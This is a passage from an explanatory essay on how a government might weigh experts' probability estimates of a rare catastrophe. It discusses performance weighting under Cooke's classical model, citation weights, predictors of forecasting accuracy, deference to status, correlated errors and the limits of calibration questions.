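Performance weights did better overall on the held-back questions because they gave narrower answers, which earned them much higher information scores. Their average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5, so the loss is modest. Still, a government that mainly fears overconfidence has less to gain from performance weights than these success rates suggest.

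Performance weights also improved the experts' central estimates, but asking for whole distributions and pooling them helped more. Cooke and colleagues used the usual practice, averaging the experts' middle values, as their baseline. Pooling whole distributions with equal weights and taking the middle of the result reduced the typical error by about 32%. Adding performance weights, which require scoring each expert, brought the total reduction to 39% (own calculation from the published error ratios).

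Critics of the model have found weaker results. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen compared the methods in 14 older studies and found that performance weights performed better in nine, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 older studies, but it disappeared when they extended the analysis to 40. These critics removed one calibration question at a time, set the weights using the others, and tested the pooled answer on the removed question.

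Cooke objects that this procedure is biased against performance weights, because removing a question shifts weight towards the expert who did worst on it, and the pooled forecast is then tested on that same question. In Cooke's example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and the other gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and the pooled chance of tails is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's, and the pooled chance of tails drops to 32%. The analyst then scores this forecast against the removed tail.

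This objection seems right, but Colson and Cooke's method leaves only two questions for scoring in a study with ten calibration questions, so the result for any one study is unreliable. The model's defenders also ran these tests and scored them by the model's own measure. Performance weights don't always do better than equal weights. In one study of surgical procedures, equal weights did better on average at every size of split.

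Performance weights can only work if some experts are reliably better than others. To check this, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. If the experts had differed only by luck, the gaps between good and bad experts would have been as wide in the shuffled panels as in the real ones. They were narrower, and the odds against this happening by chance were at least about a million to one.

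### Weights based on citations

There is little evidence that citations track accuracy, though weighting experts by them would save a government the effort of writing calibration questions. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews studies of what predicts forecasting skill. In one study of clinical trials, researchers' h-index did not correlate with the accuracy of their forecasts. In the study of cancer replications described earlier, the correlation was about 0.15. Doctors who had worked on a trial were slightly less accurate about its results than independent observers, though the difference was not significant.

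Even if a correlation of 0.15 held everywhere, it would justify only small differences in weight. Suppose the standard deviation of experts' average squared errors is about a third of the mean. An expert whose h-index is two standard deviations above average would then have an expected error about 10% below average, and would deserve about 11% more weight than a typical colleague (own calculation, with weights inversely proportional to squared error). If the government weighted experts by citation count, a pioneer with 50,000 citations would get 25 times the average weight of other panel members who average 2,000. Academic rank and peer ratings would be no better as a basis for weights, judging by the tests of economists and life scientists described earlier.

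### What identifies accurate forecasters

Atanasov and Himmelstein also analysed 515 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project. They split each person's questions into two random halves to check whether a measure from one half predicted accuracy on the other. In the table, a positive correlation means people who scored higher on the measure were more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
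|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
| Forecasts close to the group's average | 0.60 |
| Small changes when revising a forecast | 0.45 |
| Frequent revisions | 0.32 |
| Tests of reasoning ability | 0.27 |
| Knowledge of politics | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | −0.01 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Past accuracy is the best guide to how accurate a forecaster will be, and what people do while forecasting is a better guide than anything on their CVs. Fox and hedgehog thinking styles, which separated good from bad political experts in Tetlock's earlier study, had no significant relationship with accuracy here. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that people may have learned which answers to the questionnaire make them look good.

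A track record becomes useful fairly quickly. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of another tournament, the first with volunteers and the second with paid online workers. Before any questions had resolved, reasoning tests helped predict who would do well. Once 20 questions had resolved, past performance was the better predictor in both seasons. Among the volunteers, the performance measure at that stage mostly reflected how many forecasts they had made, and their accuracy became the stronger predictor only after about 40 questions.

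Himmelstein and colleagues then used predicted skill to weight the crowd's forecasts. The best weights lowered the Brier score by 13% in the first season and 5% in the second (own calculation), and elaborate measures of skill added little to simple ones. These gains are small next to the gap between 20% and 0.4%. The forecasters, few of whom were specialists, were predicting elections and commodity prices a few months ahead. Himmelstein and colleagues say it is an open question how well the results would apply where forecasters know more about the subject.

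### Do listeners follow status or track record?

People often combine opinions in their heads, without a formula. In *Evaluating expert advice in forecasting*, Önkal, Gönül and colleagues (2017) tested what influences them. Participants first saw 12 of an adviser's earlier forecasts with the outcomes. A good adviser had been wrong by 3% on average, and a poor one by 15%. Participants then forecast the prices of real but unnamed Turkish shares, received advice and could revise their forecasts. The screen described the adviser as either a well-known financial analyst or a taxi driver.

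All participants received the same advice, so any difference in how they used it came from the description or the record. The table shows how far they moved from their own forecast towards the advice, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. It excludes answers that moved away from the advice or past it, which were common among the professionals.

| Adviser | 65 business students | 82 professionals |
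|---|---|---|
| Analyst with a good record | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Analyst with a poor record | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Taxi driver with a good record | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Taxi driver with a poor record | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The students relied mostly on the adviser's record, and the adviser's status made no significant difference to them. The professionals, who regularly gave or received financial advice, used both record and status. They moved about as far towards an analyst with a poor record as towards a taxi driver with a good one.

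That is hard to defend, because only two of the 12 outcomes had fallen inside the 90% ranges given by the adviser with the poor record. A well-calibrated adviser would do that badly less than once in 100 million times (own calculation). Önkal and colleagues suggest that professionals may be sensitive to other people's status because they have status of their own. If so, officials and senior scientists may be more inclined than students to defer to a famous name.

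The experiment made track records unusually easy to use, since participants saw them just before they needed them. Someone who hears a pioneer on the news usually knows only the pioneer's status. In another of the experiments, participants saw no track record. They moved 0.47 of the way towards the famous analyst's advice, 0.24 towards the taxi driver's, and 0.40 when the adviser was not described. Most of the gap between the analyst and the taxi driver therefore came from participants discounting the taxi driver's advice, not from giving the analyst's extra weight.

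### How many independent opinions?

The 3% in the opening example came from a panel, and it might seem that a panel of ten should count ten times as much as one pioneer. That would be right only if the ten made independent errors. Suppose that each expert's error has variance *σ*² and that every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*. The average of *n* such experts has an error variance of *σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]/*n*. The average of *m* independent experts would have a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting these equal shows how many independent experts the group is worth:

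*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Ten experts whose errors have a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.5 are together about as informative as 1.8 independent experts. Adding more experts with the same correlation hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent experts can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which here is two.

Suppose the government hears from one pioneer, ten panel members and forty forecasters, and everyone within a group gives that group's figure. A simple average of the probabilities is 1.3%, because 40 of the 51 people are forecasters. If errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5 and the groups are independent of each other, the panel is equivalent to 1.8 independent people and the forecasters to 2.0. Weighting the groups by these numbers, with the pioneer still counted as one, raises the average to 5.5% (own calculation).

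Estimating *ρ* is the hard part. On questions with known answers, an analyst can measure how often experts err in the same direction. For a single question about a distant catastrophe, the government has to guess *ρ* from what the experts have in common, such as their training, employers and sources of data.

A person's forecast can also deserve extra weight because it differs from the others. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom agree while one disagrees. The 19 may all be relying on the same information, and the other may know something they don't. One way to account for this is to score people by how much the group's accuracy drops when the analyst leaves them out, but that again requires questions with known answers.

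### Why calibration questions may not carry over

A government could ask its pioneer, panel and forecasters twenty questions whose answers will be known within a year. It could then identify anyone who is badly overconfident, but it would learn much less about whose estimate of a catastrophe to believe.

Calibration questions, which test experts against known answers, work best when they closely resemble the question of interest. An expert on volcanoes can be tested on past eruptions, but no past case closely resembles the loss of control over a very capable AI system. The usual questions ask for values that the true answer has a 5%, 50% or 95% chance of falling below, and ten or twenty of them can't show whether someone can tell a 3% risk from a 0.4% risk. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, short-run accuracy had no detectable relationship with participants' long-run estimates.

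The classical model can also put most or all of the weight on one expert. In at least 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the optimised weights gave the same result as relying on the single best expert. That may be sensible for bacteria in beef, but it is very risky when the calibration questions barely resemble the question being asked. A cautious government could mix performance weights with equal weights. Expert A in the earlier example had 99% of the performance weight and would have 50% under equal weighting. If the government thinks there is a 30% chance that skill on the calibration questions carries over, it could give A 0.3 × 99% + 0.7 × 50%, or about 65%.

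Atanasov and Himmelstein expect the most useful measure in long-run tournaments to be how close people's forecasts are to the group's average, because it can be calculated before the outcome is known. They accept that this is less useful for identifying accurate people with unusual views. A pioneer who is right about a danger that everyone else has missed would score badly.

### A pioneer's argument and a pioneer's number

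Pooling uses only the pioneer's 20% estimate, but the pioneer may also have an argument, such as a description of how the harm would happen, which other people can check regardless of who made it. It would be better to show everyone the argument and ask them to forecast again than to give the pioneer extra weight for it. Once the panel and the forecasters have studied the argument, their own estimates should already reflect it, so the extra weight would count it twice.

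The argument can justify an investigation even when the pioneer's estimate gets little weight. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $10 billion and a ban certain to prevent it would cost $500 million. The ban is worth its cost only if the risk is above 5%, so the government would impose it after averaging the probabilities (7.8%) but not after averaging the log-odds (3.0%). Suppose also that a $2 million investigation has a one in ten chance of finding a cheap way to prevent the catastrophe. The investigation is worth its cost at any risk above 0.2% (own calculation). Even the forecasters' estimate of 0.4% is above that threshold, so the government can start investigating before it decides which estimate to accept.

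In 1934, a government that believed Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power could still have paid a laboratory to test Szilard's idea of a chain reaction by checking which elements give off extra neutrons.
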